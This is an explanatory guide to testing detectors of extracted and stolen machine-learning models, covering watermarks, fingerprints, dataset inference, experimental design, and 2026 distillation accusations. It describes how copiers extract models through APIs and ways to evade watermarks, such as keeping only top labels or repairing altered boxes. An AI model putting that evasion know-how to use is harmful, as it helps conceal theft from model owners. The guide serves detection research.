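# How to Test Detectors of Extracted and Stolen Models

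## What a stolen-model detector is and how one is tested

A stolen-model detector is a procedure for judging whether someone made a machine-learning model by copying another one. The owner of a *protected model* (many papers call it the victim, or the teacher) runs the detector on a *suspect model*, typically one that a competitor offers, and gets back a score or a yes-or-no verdict. Because the verdict may be wrong and the owner may want to use it in court, researchers test detectors first. They make some models by copying and others without copying, then check whether the detector's scores differ between the two groups.

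### Copying a model through its answers

A trained model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. One way to steal a model is to take its weights, by breaking into the owner's servers or obtaining a leaked copy. The thief then has an identical model and can try to disguise it by training it a little further (fine-tuning) or deleting some of the weights (pruning).

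*Model extraction* is copying a model by querying it, which requires no break-in. Companies sell the use of their models over an API, a connection through which a customer's program sends inputs and receives answers. The copier sends many inputs, records each answer, and trains a new model to give the same answers. To the provider, this can look like ordinary use. The new model, called the *extracted model*, can have a different design, and its weights may be nothing like the original's, so comparing the two sets of weights would reveal little.

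The two models share behaviour, and the match can be close. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, extracted a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The protected model classified 92.8% of reviews correctly. A model trained on the probabilities it returned reached 92.0%, and one trained on only its labels reached 91.3%, even though the copier had sent just half of the task's training texts and never used their true labels.

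People also call this distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word to a 2015 method in which the new model learns to match the old one's whole probability distribution. The word is now used more loosely for training on any outputs of a stronger model. Much of this is legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. So even when a detector correctly finds that one model derives from another, whether that was theft depends on who gave permission for what.

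### The accusations of 2026

The question has become political. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The same month, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and alleged, among other things, that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5.

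China's government rejects these claims. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also follow (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). None of the three laboratories had answered Anthropic's February post when TechInformed covered it. In July, before the advisory, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its gains to original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Two days later, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) described researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims.

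Anthropic attributed the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, and in some cases reports from industry partners. Its post mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", but this refers to how customers behave on the API rather than how models behave. The agencies describe how companies gained access, and advise providers to watch prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use. Such evidence helps identify who collected the answers, but is much less useful for identifying which finished model, if any, was trained on them.

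The two do not always occur together. Anthropic's September report says laboratories also buy stored conversations from resellers, which they can do without opening an account. It also says Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. If that is right, an outsider whose test requests were passed on would have found a strong resemblance to Claude because they were measuring Claude itself.

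Detecting extraction from query traffic is a separate research problem with its own tests. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how far a batch of 1,500 queries as a whole departs from past normal traffic. The detector raises an alarm when the departure exceeds the 95th percentile of the differences between normal batches. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. When extraction queries made up 10% of each batch, it caught 93.7% of the batches, and at 5% it caught 59%. Such dilution is a realistic concern, because Anthropic describes a proxy network that mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

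That experiment tested batches of queries, so its 0.3% false-alarm rate measures how often traffic was wrongly flagged, not how often a detector that examines finished models would wrongly flag one. Traffic monitoring also works only while the copying is going on. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Even if that is right, any model already trained on earlier harvests still exists, and the only way to learn more about it is to examine the model itself.

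### Watermarks and fingerprints

Detectors of finished models come in two main kinds. One is the *watermark*, a secret signal that the owner puts into the protected model or its answers in the hope that copies will carry it. Early watermarks were suited to detecting stolen weights. The owner would hide a pattern in the weights, or train the model to give an odd answer to a few secret images, and then check the suspect model for the same pattern or answers. These watermarks work less well against extraction. *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking* (Yang, Dang and Chang, 2019) showed that distillation removed existing watermarks. It attributed this to the watermark's independence from the main task, which lets a new model learn the task without learning the watermark.

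Zhao and colleagues therefore put the signal into the ordinary answers. A secret key turns each input text into a number between 0 and 1. For about half of the inputs, the provider uses that number to shift the probability of one chosen label along a cosine wave. At the strength they used, a probability of 60% becomes a value between 43% and 71%. A model trained on these answers learns the wave along with the task. To check a suspect model, the provider gives it texts, sorts its probabilities by the secret numbers, and looks for a peak at the wave's frequency. Someone with the wrong key sees no clear wave.

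A *fingerprint* is a trait that the protected model already has, such as the mistakes it makes. Any two competent image classifiers will agree on most photographs because both are right. But if the protected model makes a hundred errors, such as taking a certain husky for a wolf or a certain teapot for a hat, and the suspect gives the same wrong answers to most of them, copying begins to look likely. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) surveys a range of fingerprints. Some rely on shared mistakes like these, while many others use inputs that the owner has altered to lie near the boundary between two answers.

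The owner must add a watermark before the copying starts, and it lowers the model's accuracy somewhat (by less than five percentage points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments). A fingerprint needs no advance preparation and doesn't change the model. But two honest developers who train on the same data may well end up with models that share some mistakes, which can cause a false alarm. Fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms, as Godinot and colleagues point out, so their reliability has to be judged almost entirely by experiment.

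### The test, step by step

The experiment usually goes like this.

1. Fix a protected model. If the detector is a watermark, put the watermark in now.
2. Train extracted models on the protected model's answers. Give each its own *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. These are the positive cases.
3. Train *independent models*, which use neither the protected model's answers nor its weights. These are the negative cases, and a careless choice here can make the test far too easy.
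4. Run the detector on every suspect from both groups, with the same *probe set* (the inputs on which it queries a suspect), and write down the scores.
5. Rank all the suspects from most to least suspicious.
6. Measure how well the ranking separates the groups, for instance with average precision, which reaches 1 when every extracted model stands above every independent one.

Zhao and colleagues followed this outline on four language tasks. For each task, they trained ten extracted models and compared them with twenty negative cases.

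The test uses thirty models, although a real dispute involves only two, because scores vary a good deal within each group and a single pair would not show this variation. One of the detectors in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, adapted from an earlier method called DeepJudge, measures the distance between a suspect's answers and the protected model's. A small distance is suspicious. On the task of finding names in news text, with bare labels as the copied answers, the ten extracted models had distances from 0.011 to 0.052. The largest was almost five times the smallest, even though all ten models came from the same protected model, with different random starting weights. The negative cases had distances from 0.009 to 0.274.

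Now imagine the test with one model from each group. An experimenter who happened to draw the extracted model at 0.011 and the negative case at 0.274 would report an excellent detector. With the extracted model at 0.052 and the negative case at 0.009, the same detector points at the wrong model. (Ten of the twenty negative cases were themselves extracted from the same protected model without its watermark. A comparison of answers would naturally place those close to it, so some of the overlap may come from how the experimenters filled the group.)

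A detector that assigns scores at random will rank one extracted model above one independent model half of the time. With ten positive and twenty negative cases, there are 30,045,015 ways to distribute the positives over the ranks, and only one puts all ten on top. A perfect ranking of thirty models is therefore very unlikely to be luck, though it may still result from an easy set of negatives.

Godinot and colleagues list four properties that a fingerprint should have, and the list serves for watermarks as well:

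- **Effectiveness:** the detector flags an exact copy with high probability.
- **Robustness:** it still flags a copy after fine-tuning, pruning or extraction.
- **Uniqueness:** it does not flag models that others made on their own.
- **Efficiency:** it needs few queries to the suspect and few data samples.

The ranking gives evidence about the first three if the experiment includes the right models. Testing a detector on ten extracted models, for example, does not show whether it can detect pruned ones. The ranking does not measure efficiency, so a fair comparison of two detectors has to give both the same number of queries.

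In the formal definition behind the list, the detector takes the protected model *h* and the suspect *h′*. If *h′* = *h*, it must answer "copied" with probability above 2/3; if *h′* ≠ *h*, it must answer "not copied" with probability above 2/3. The owner can raise this accuracy, which is low for an accusation of theft, by repeating the procedure with fresh random inputs and taking a majority vote. If the errors in separate runs are independent, a detector that is right exactly two times in three is right 74% of the time on a vote of three runs, and over 99% on a vote of fifty-one. The extra runs require more queries, which makes detection less efficient.

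An extracted model almost never agrees with *h* on every input, so on a literal reading of the definition it counts as a different model, and the detector should clear it. The robustness requirement is meant to prevent this by asking the detector to flag "slightly modified" versions too. But an extracted model can differ from *h* on more inputs than some independent model does, and probing can't establish how much difference makes a model independent. In the test, the experimenters instead classify suspects by how they were trained. They know which ones learned from the protected model's answers because they trained them.

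## Making the extracted models

Researchers have no collection of models that competitors verifiably stole, so they test detectors on copies they make themselves. The results then hold for thieves who use roughly the same methods, so how the copies are made matters as much as the detector.

### From queries to a copy

The thief first chooses *queries*, the inputs to send to the protected model. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used half of the training texts. The thief then collects the model's answer to each query. A classifier returns either one label (a *hard label*) or a probability for every possible label (a *soft label*). Next, the thief trains a new model on the queries and answers, which Zhao and colleagues did for twenty passes. The last step is to check that the new model can perform the protected model's task.

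Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers lie from those in the training set. For hard labels, Zhao and colleagues use cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ

For soft labels they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

L = Σᵢ yᵢ log(yᵢ / qᵢ)

Here *i* runs over the possible labels, yᵢ is the protected model's output for label *i*, and qᵢ is the copy's probability for it. With a hard label, yᵢ is 1 for the returned label and 0 for all others, so the cross-entropy is −log q for the returned label.

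Suppose the protected model gives a film review a 60% chance of being positive, while the half-trained copy gives it 90%. If the thief received only the label "positive" (a hard label), the copy's loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Moving the copy back to 60% would raise the loss to 0.51, so training pushes it towards 100%. If the thief received both probabilities (a soft label), the loss is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, which falls to zero only when the copy also gives 60%. A copy trained on soft labels therefore learns not only the predicted label but also how close the review was to the boundary between positive and negative and, in tasks with many labels, which wrong answers came close.

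A watermark in the probabilities therefore passes directly into a soft-label copy. Whether it reaches a hard-label copy depends on how the provider picks the label. Zhao and colleagues draw the label at random, using the shifted probabilities. For example, the watermark shifts a review the model rates 95% positive to somewhere between 68% and 96%. Random draws return "positive" correspondingly more or less often, so the wave survives in the average over many reviews. If the provider always returned the most likely label, that review would be labeled "positive" every time and would show no wave. On a two-label task, only reviews that the model placed between 30% and 70% could still show a trace of it.

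The random draws reduce accuracy, which on film reviews fell from 92.5% with the most likely label to 88.4%. They also block a simple way to evade detection. A thief who receives probabilities can use one line of code to keep only the top label from each answer, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this can erase the watermark. A test in which every copy trains on the raw probabilities would miss this evasion.

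### Choices that change what a copy inherits

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and recommend that experimenters spell out what the thief knows and can do. This means stating:

- which outputs the thief sees (labels, probabilities, or explanations of the answers);
- how many queries the thief may send;
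- how the thief's data relates to the protected model's training data;
- whether the copy has the same architecture, meaning the same design of network;
- whether the copy starts from random weights or from a model that someone has already trained.

Papers differ in how they describe the relation between the two data sets. If the owner trains on one half of a data set and the thief queries with the other half, some papers call the thief's data "original" and others call it merely similar. Oliynyk and colleagues count it as original, and they also ask experimenters to check for accidental overlap.

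*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) shows how much these choices matter. It tested 180 extraction set-ups against each of three image classifiers. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and returned only labels. The table gives some results for one of the three, a ResNet-34 trained from random weights. Agreement is the share of 10,000 test images on which the copy and the original gave the same label.

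| Copy's architecture | Query images | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 51.0% |
| SimpleNet | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 91.4% |
| SimpleNet | AI-generated | 45,000 | 68.3% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 93.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CINIC-10 (similar photographs) | 45,000 | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18 | AI-generated | 45,000 | 77.3% |
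| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 93.5% |

A detector that compares answers has little evidence when a copy agrees with the original on only half of them, although agreement and detectability are different things. The source of the images mattered a good deal for both SimpleNet and ResNet-18. The architecture hardly mattered with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, but SimpleNet's agreement was nine points lower than ResNet-18's with as many generated images, and 31 points lower with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Starting weights may explain some of these gaps, because the ResNet copies began from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, while SimpleNet always began from scratch. With 45,000 generated images, SimpleNet's agreement dropped from 68.3% to 51.0% when it copied a ResNet-34 that had itself started from ImageNet weights.

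A thief may also mix the protected model's answers with data from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues say their watermark is hard to detect when watermarked answers make up only a small part of the copy's training data, or when the thief sends only a few queries.

After training the copy, the thief may fine-tune it, prune it, or quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the model) as ways of making "pirated" models, along with combinations such as pruning followed by fine-tuning. A single detection rate for such a mixed group can hide a weakness against extraction, since copies of the weights are generally easier to recognise than extracted models. *IrisFP* also uses a set of pirated models to select its fingerprints and set the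 thresholds. A detector built this way needs to be tested on new copies, preferably made with recipes that weren't used to build it.

### Checking that the extraction worked

Two measures describe how good a copy is. For a protected model *h*, a copy *h′* and N test inputs *x* with true answers *y*:

accuracy = (number of inputs with h′(x) = y) / N

fidelity = (number of inputs with h′(x) = h(x)) / N

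Fidelity is the agreement shown in the table above. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both fidelity and accuracy, because the copy's accuracy means little without the protected model's accuracy for comparison, and many papers leave fidelity out. They also found that 29 of the 47 papers do not report which weights the copy started from.

One number is not enough to describe a copy, as the last one in the table shows. It classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the protected model, presumably because it was pretrained on ImageNet. Its fidelity was 93.5%, which is not strong evidence of copying by itself, because any two models with these accuracies must agree on at least 90.3% of the images (96.7 + 93.6 − 100), however they were trained.

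The protected model got 639 of the 10,000 images wrong, and the copy gave the same wrong answer on 135 of them, or 21%. On the images that the protected model got right, the copy matched it 98% of the time. For the other two protected models, same-design copies reproduced 44% and 51% of the mistakes. Whether 21% is enough for a fingerprint based on shared mistakes depends on how many of the same mistakes an independent model makes.

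The check also needs the right test images. One ResNet-18 copy trained on generated images reached a fidelity of 97.5% on further generated images, but only 74.0% on real ones. Anyone who tested it only on generated images would badly overrate it. Even fidelity on real images is a poor guide to how well a copy matches the original on the altered, near-boundary inputs that many fingerprints use. For those, researchers can measure whether alterations that fool the copy also fool the original. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered such results for twelve papers, but the papers allowed alterations ranging in size from 0.01 to 0.9, so their figures are not comparable.

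A copy that cannot do the task is a poor test of a detector. In *Copy, Right?*, which introduced DeepJudge, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) made copies by three extraction methods. One of them, JBA, starts from a few real inputs and generates variations on them. On CIFAR-10, the JBA copies were 40% accurate, against 85% for the protected model, and DeepJudge failed to flag them. Chen and colleagues do not regard these copies as successful extractions, which is fair. The case is less clear for handwritten digits, where DeepJudge also missed the JBA copies, because those were 84% accurate, against 98.5% for the original, and might still be useful to someone.

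Chen and colleagues conclude that the better the extraction, the easier it is to detect. This mostly held within a single training run, where the distance between copy and original shrank as the copy improved (JBA was again the exception). It did not hold between methods, where the way a model is extracted can matter more than the quality of the copy. On CIFAR-10, copies made with the Knockoff method, which queries with a ready-made set of related images, reached 74% accuracy. Copies made with ESA, which builds its queries out of random noise, reached only 67%, but on one of DeepJudge's distance measures they were 0.14 from the original, compared with 0.72 for the Knockoff copies.

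Experimenters should decide what counts as a successful extraction before they run the detector. They could, for instance, require the copy's accuracy to be within five points of the protected model's. If they discard weak copies only after seeing the detector's scores, they can dismiss almost any missed detection as a failed extraction.

### What a different seed changes

Papers often describe their copies as differing in the random seed, but a seed may fix the copy's starting weights, the order of the training data, or which inputs the thief picks as queries. If the protected model's answers are partly random, a seed may also fix those answers. An experimenter who trains ten copies on one set of answers varies only the starting weights and the order of the data.

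Copies with different starting weights may still start out nearly alike. Zhao and colleagues' protected models are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model whose trained weights are public. If their copies also started from those weights, only the small output layer's starting weights were random.

A model's starting weights can leave traces that remain after training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that language models of the Qwen design still matched their own random starting state after training, even when models with different seeds had learned from the same data in the same order. If all the copies in a detection test share one set of starting weights and the independent models have others, a detector sensitive to these traces could separate the groups without detecting anything taken from the protected model. Using the same list of starting seeds for both groups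 avoids this problem.

Using more seeds still produces copies of one protected model, with one watermark key, by one recipe. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of the distance between runs was 0.02 for Knockoff copies and 0.03 for ESA copies. The gap between the two methods was 0.57, so ten more runs of Knockoff would not have shown that copies like ESA's exist.

A thief can extract a model under many different conditions. Oliynyk and colleagues combine four kinds of query data, three kinds of output, and same or different architecture into 24 scenarios, without counting differences in the number of queries or the starting weights. Ten models extracted with the same recipe and different random seeds cover only one of these scenarios. The review found no published attack for a quarter of the 24. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks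 for Ownership Protection*, treat the possible pirated models as an infinite set and approximate it with a finite pool. They acknowledge that the resulting error depends on which models are in the pool and cannot be determined theoretically, although their detector's performance stayed stable when they varied the pool.

If a test can include only thirty copies, making them with ten recipes and three seeds per recipe would show more about how well the detector works on an unknown thief's copy than using thirty seeds of one recipe. The estimate for each recipe would be rougher, though.

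### A worked case: watermarked bounding boxes

In *Bounding-box Watermarking*, Koda and Morikawa (2024) used thirty seeds per recipe and also varied the recipe. They worked with object detectors, models that find things in a picture and return a category and a *bounding box* (the rectangle around the object) for each. The provider picks a compact cluster of similar-looking objects, the *trigger objects*. In one data set these were mostly compact cars. The provider then returns slightly enlarged or shrunken boxes for the trigger objects and leaves all other answers unchanged. A thief who trains on these answers gets a model that draws boxes of the wrong size around compact cars.

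On each of three image collections, they tried six box sizes and three shares of trigger objects, with thirty extracted models per setting, for a total of 1,620 watermarked copies. They compared these with thirty independent models trained on the same images with the correct boxes. They also measured the score on copies of the protected model that had no watermark.

To score a suspect, the owner runs both models on the same images and keeps the objects that both find, with the same category and well-overlapping boxes. For each object, the owner divides the suspect's box width by the protected model's, does the same for height, and multiplies the two ratios. (If the watermark shrinks boxes, the ratios are turned upside down.) The *suspiciousness score* is

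S = (average for trigger objects) / (average for other objects)

An independent model should score about 1. A copy that has fully learned to enlarge each side of the box by 10% scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Dividing by the value for the other objects cancels any general tendency to draw large boxes.

The next table shows how well the score separated the groups when the watermark enlarged the boxes. It reports the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen extracted model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

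| Images (share of trigger objects) | No watermark | 5% larger | 10% larger | 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (2%) | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (3%) | 38.1% | 90.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Pedestrians (5%) | 87.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

On the photographs, the watermark clearly produced the separation, since copies without it scored lower than independent models (an AUC of 7.8%). On the pedestrians, much of the separation was present without the watermark (87.1%). Koda and Morikawa found that the unwatermarked copies had happened to learn larger boxes for the trigger objects. With thirty models in each group, variation between seeds would rarely move the AUC more than 15 points from 50%, so it probably explains neither figure. More seeds would only have reproduced the accident, because every copy in a row of the table shares one protected model and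 one choice of trigger objects. The accident could as easily have hurt detection. When the provider shrank the same pedestrians' boxes by 5%, the shrinking and the copies' tendency to learn larger boxes cancelled out, and the AUC was 50.6%.

The copies mostly worked. Koda and Morikawa measured them with mAP50, a standard mean average precision score for how well a model detects objects. Unwatermarked copies scored 67.4% on photographs (70.8% for the protected model), 82.4% on traffic signs (96.6%) and 31.6% on pedestrians (37.4%), and the watermark barely changed these figures. Copies with a different architecture, Faster R-CNN, gave an AUC of 100% on the first two collections and 48% on pedestrians, where their mAP50 was only 11.7%. Koda and Morikawa argue that such a failed extraction does not need to be detected. That is reasonable, but the argument would be stronger if they had decided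 beforehand what mAP50 counts as failure.

They also fine-tuned each copy on clean images with correct boxes, using a set one-tenth the size of the thief's data. The watermark survived as long as the copy still worked, and the results were similar when they pruned the copies. But the clean images gave the thief little chance to make a copy unlearn the watermark, because those for traffic signs contained no trigger objects and those for pedestrians contained between 3 and 12.

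A thief who looks for altered boxes and repairs them before training weakens detection more. Koda and Morikawa assumed a thief who could find and repair 80% of them. With boxes 10% larger, the AUC fell from 99.9% to 59.0% on traffic signs and from 99.0% to 85.8% on pedestrians. They consider such a thief unusually capable, because the protected model's boxes are somewhat inaccurate on ordinary objects too, which makes the altered ones hard to pick out.

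## Making the independent models

A test can show only that a detector distinguishes copies from the kinds of independent model tested, so what a good result means depends on which kinds the experimenters choose.

Suppose a detector only counts how often a suspect gives the same label as a protected film-review classifier, which is right 93% of the time. A close copy might agree with the protected model on 95% of reviews, while a two-label model trained for an unrelated task would agree on about half. A cut-off of 80% would separate these two groups perfectly. But a competitor's independently trained classifier that is also right 93% of the time must agree with the protected model on at least 86% of reviews (93 + 93 − 100). The detector would flag it, along with every other film-review classifier that is at least 87% accurate.

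According to *LiteGuard* (2026), every ownership check runs the risk that an innocent model happens to give matching answers on a limited set of queries. A stricter threshold makes such matches rarer, but the detector then misses more copies. Experimenters who use only easy negatives may never notice this trade-off.

### Negatives from easy to hard

The more an independent model has in common with the protected model, the harder it is to tell from a copy.

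| Independent model | What a detector could mistake for copying |
|---|---|
| Other task or unrelated data | Traits that almost any trained model has |
| Same task, other data | Correct answers |
| Same data and true labels, new seed | Mistakes that come from the data |
| Same data, architecture and recipe, new seed | Mistakes that come from the data and the design together |
| Same pretrained starting point | Traces of the shared starting weights |

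The order is rough, partly because a shared starting point can occur with any of the other conditions, as when two companies fine-tune the same public model on different data. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes innocent suspects trained on unrelated data from those trained on data that closely resembles the owner's without overlapping it, and calls the second case harder.

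That second case is also likely in a real dispute. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two companies that buy training data from one vendor, which generates a separate synthetic set for each client from the same distribution. Two companies in the same narrow field may also end up with similar data without sharing a supplier.

Whether a model is a negative depends on the accusation. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced a method for detecting whether a suspect has learned from the owner's training data. In one experiment, they treated a public classifier trained on ImageNet as the protected model. They counted it as a success when the detector flagged two other public models, AlexNet and Inception V3, because both had also been trained on ImageNet. In a test for model extraction, the same two models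 would be hard negatives, and flagging them would be two false alarms, because neither had learned from the protected model's answers.

### Copies made without the watermark

In one control, used mainly for watermarks, experimenters switch the watermark off, extract copies from the protected model by the usual recipe, and add them to the negative group. These copies differ systematically from the positives only in the watermark, so if a watermark detector consistently ranks the positives higher, it must be responding to the watermark. Zhao and colleagues included such copies in their tests, as did Koda and Morikawa.

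A fingerprint that measures similarity should flag these copies, because for its purposes they are stolen models. Suppose a test has ten watermarked copies as positives, with ten unwatermarked copies and ten independent models as negatives. An ideal fingerprint gives all twenty copies high scores and the ten independent models low ones. A randomly chosen positive then scores higher than an independent model every time, but higher than an unwatermarked copy only half the time, so the AUC is 75%. A perfect watermark gets 100% on the same models. The fingerprint's AUC is lower only because the test counts the unwatermarked copies it correctly flags as false positives.

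A watermark test also needs ordinary independent models, because a model that never learned from the protected model could still show the signal by accident. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used two controls, though neither quite serves this purpose.

Their watermark is a set of special words that a hidden instruction tells the protected model, a version of ChatGPT, to include in each answer. The owner records the words for each question. The copier fine-tunes an open language model on 4,000 of these answers. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the same questions and measures what share of each reply consists of the words recorded for that question.

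The first control was the open model before any fine-tuning (the base model). The second, which Pang and colleagues call the legitimate model, was the same open model fine-tuned on answers without the watermark. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each copy's scores with each control's. For every possible score, this test calculates the share of each model's replies at or below that score, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. The table gives the average p-values for two collections of questions.

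| Questions | Open model | Copy against base model | Copy against legitimate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | GPT-2 Large | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| HC3 | Llama 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| HC3 | Mistral | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| WILD | GPT-2 Large | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| WILD | Llama 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴² |
| WILD | Mistral | 6 × 10⁻²¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹²² |

In ten repetitions, with 4,000 samples each, no copy had a p-value above 0.05 and no control had one below it.

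The p-values are tiny largely because there are so many replies. With 4,000 replies from each model, a gap of about eight percentage points is enough for a p-value of 10⁻¹². That is very good evidence that a particular copy writes differently from a particular control, but sending more questions to the same two models can't show how a different innocent model would score.

The base model is the easier control. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers changes how a model writes, so a fine-tuned model's scores could differ from the base model's even without a watermark. Comparison with the legitimate model rules out that explanation. Pang and colleagues define the legitimate model as one that did not use the protected model's outputs, but they trained it on the same ChatGPT model's answers to the same questions, leaving out only the watermark instruction. It is therefore an unwatermarked copy, which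 makes it a proper negative for testing their watermark, but a fingerprint test would have to count it as stolen.

The experiment lacks an open model fine-tuned on, say, human-written answers. Pang and colleagues did score texts from eight existing collections, most of them written by people, to set the threshold for a quicker version of the check. In each collection, they averaged the scores of the 1% of texts richest in watermark words. The highest average was 0.0995, so their threshold of 0.11 leaves little margin.

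### How dataset inference works

Dataset inference, Maini and colleagues' method, relies on the distance between an image and a classifier's nearest decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Training tends to push these boundaries away from the training examples, so an image from the training set tends to lie a little further from the nearest boundary than a new image does. A copy of the model can inherit some of this difference. The difference is too small to prove anything about one image, but it can show up in an average over several.

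The method has five steps.

1. The owner takes some private images, which the protected model trained on, and some public images, which it did not.
2. The owner adds noise to each image in growing steps until the protected model changes its label, and records the distance. Thirty such walks in random directions give thirty distances per image.
3. A small network learns to tell private images from public ones by these distances.
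4. The owner measures the same distances on the suspect, for a few private and a few public images, and the small network scores them.
5. A t-test compares the average scores of the two groups. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 0.01, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

With ten private images from CIFAR-10, models extracted from the protected model's labels or from its probabilities both had p-values around 10⁻⁴. An independent model, used as the control, had a p-value of 0.675. Maini and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they could verify the method's confidence without the control and had included it only to make the contrast clearer.

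### Innocent models that dataset inference flags

Szyller and colleagues point out that the control had trained on the same public images that the small network learns from. This made it an unusually easy negative. A model trained on the public images should keep those images further from its boundaries, which biases the comparison towards finding the model independent. The control was also a poor classifier, because it had trained on CIFAR-10's 10,000 public test images rather than the 50,000 training images.

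One experiment used a harder negative. It split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves, then trained the protected model on one half and an independent model with the same design on the other. It kept the original code and changed only the data. The table gives averages over five runs, each with ten private images. It also includes the same experiment on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

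| Suspect | Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | p-value on CIFAR-10 | p-value on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | First half | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model | Second half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² |
| Original control | Public test images | 64% | 0.46 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged the independent model with high confidence, although that model was trained on none of the owner's images. On CIFAR-100, the result was borderline. Checking more private images, up to 100, made the false positive stronger. Szyller and colleagues also tried giving the small network more training data, including some of the independent model's training data, and then making the network larger. The p-values for the independent model on CIFAR-10 were still 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷.

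Part of their explanation is mathematical. Maini and colleagues had analysed a simplified linear classifier whose inputs contain D coordinates of pure noise, and proved that the method almost always gives the right answer when D is large. Their proof averages over all m training examples. Szyller and colleagues redid the calculation for an owner who checks only k of them and flags the suspect if the difference between the averages is more than half of what a stolen model would show. The chance of flagging an independent model is then

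P(false alarm) = 1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In Maini and colleagues' own example, m is 50,000 and D is 900. If the owner checks all 50,000 examples, the chance of a false alarm is around 10⁻²⁶. With ten examples it is 44%.

This formula overstates the problem for the published detector, which uses a significance test instead of a fixed cut-off. When ten examples are too noisy to support a decision, such a test should usually return "inconclusive". The experiment is better evidence because it used the real procedure.

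The experimental result is surprising because the independent model had trained on neither the private images nor the public ones. If the two sets were random draws from the same distribution, the model should respond to them similarly, and a test with a limit of 0.01 should flag it about once in a hundred tries. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data have similar boundaries, so the small network will find in the independent model whatever it detects in the protected one. They may well be right, but this does not explain why a model trained on neither set should respond to them differently. Either the private and public images differ in some way unrelated to training, or the measurement treats them differently.

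An experiment in Maini and colleagues' appendix produced no false alarm. It used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that comes with a large extra set of images. An innocent model trained only on the extra set had a p-value of 0.308, and the p-value rose as the owner checked more images. When the model's training data also included 30% of the owner's images, the p-value dropped to 0.008. So the false alarms do not occur with every data set, and an owner would have to test for them on data like their own.

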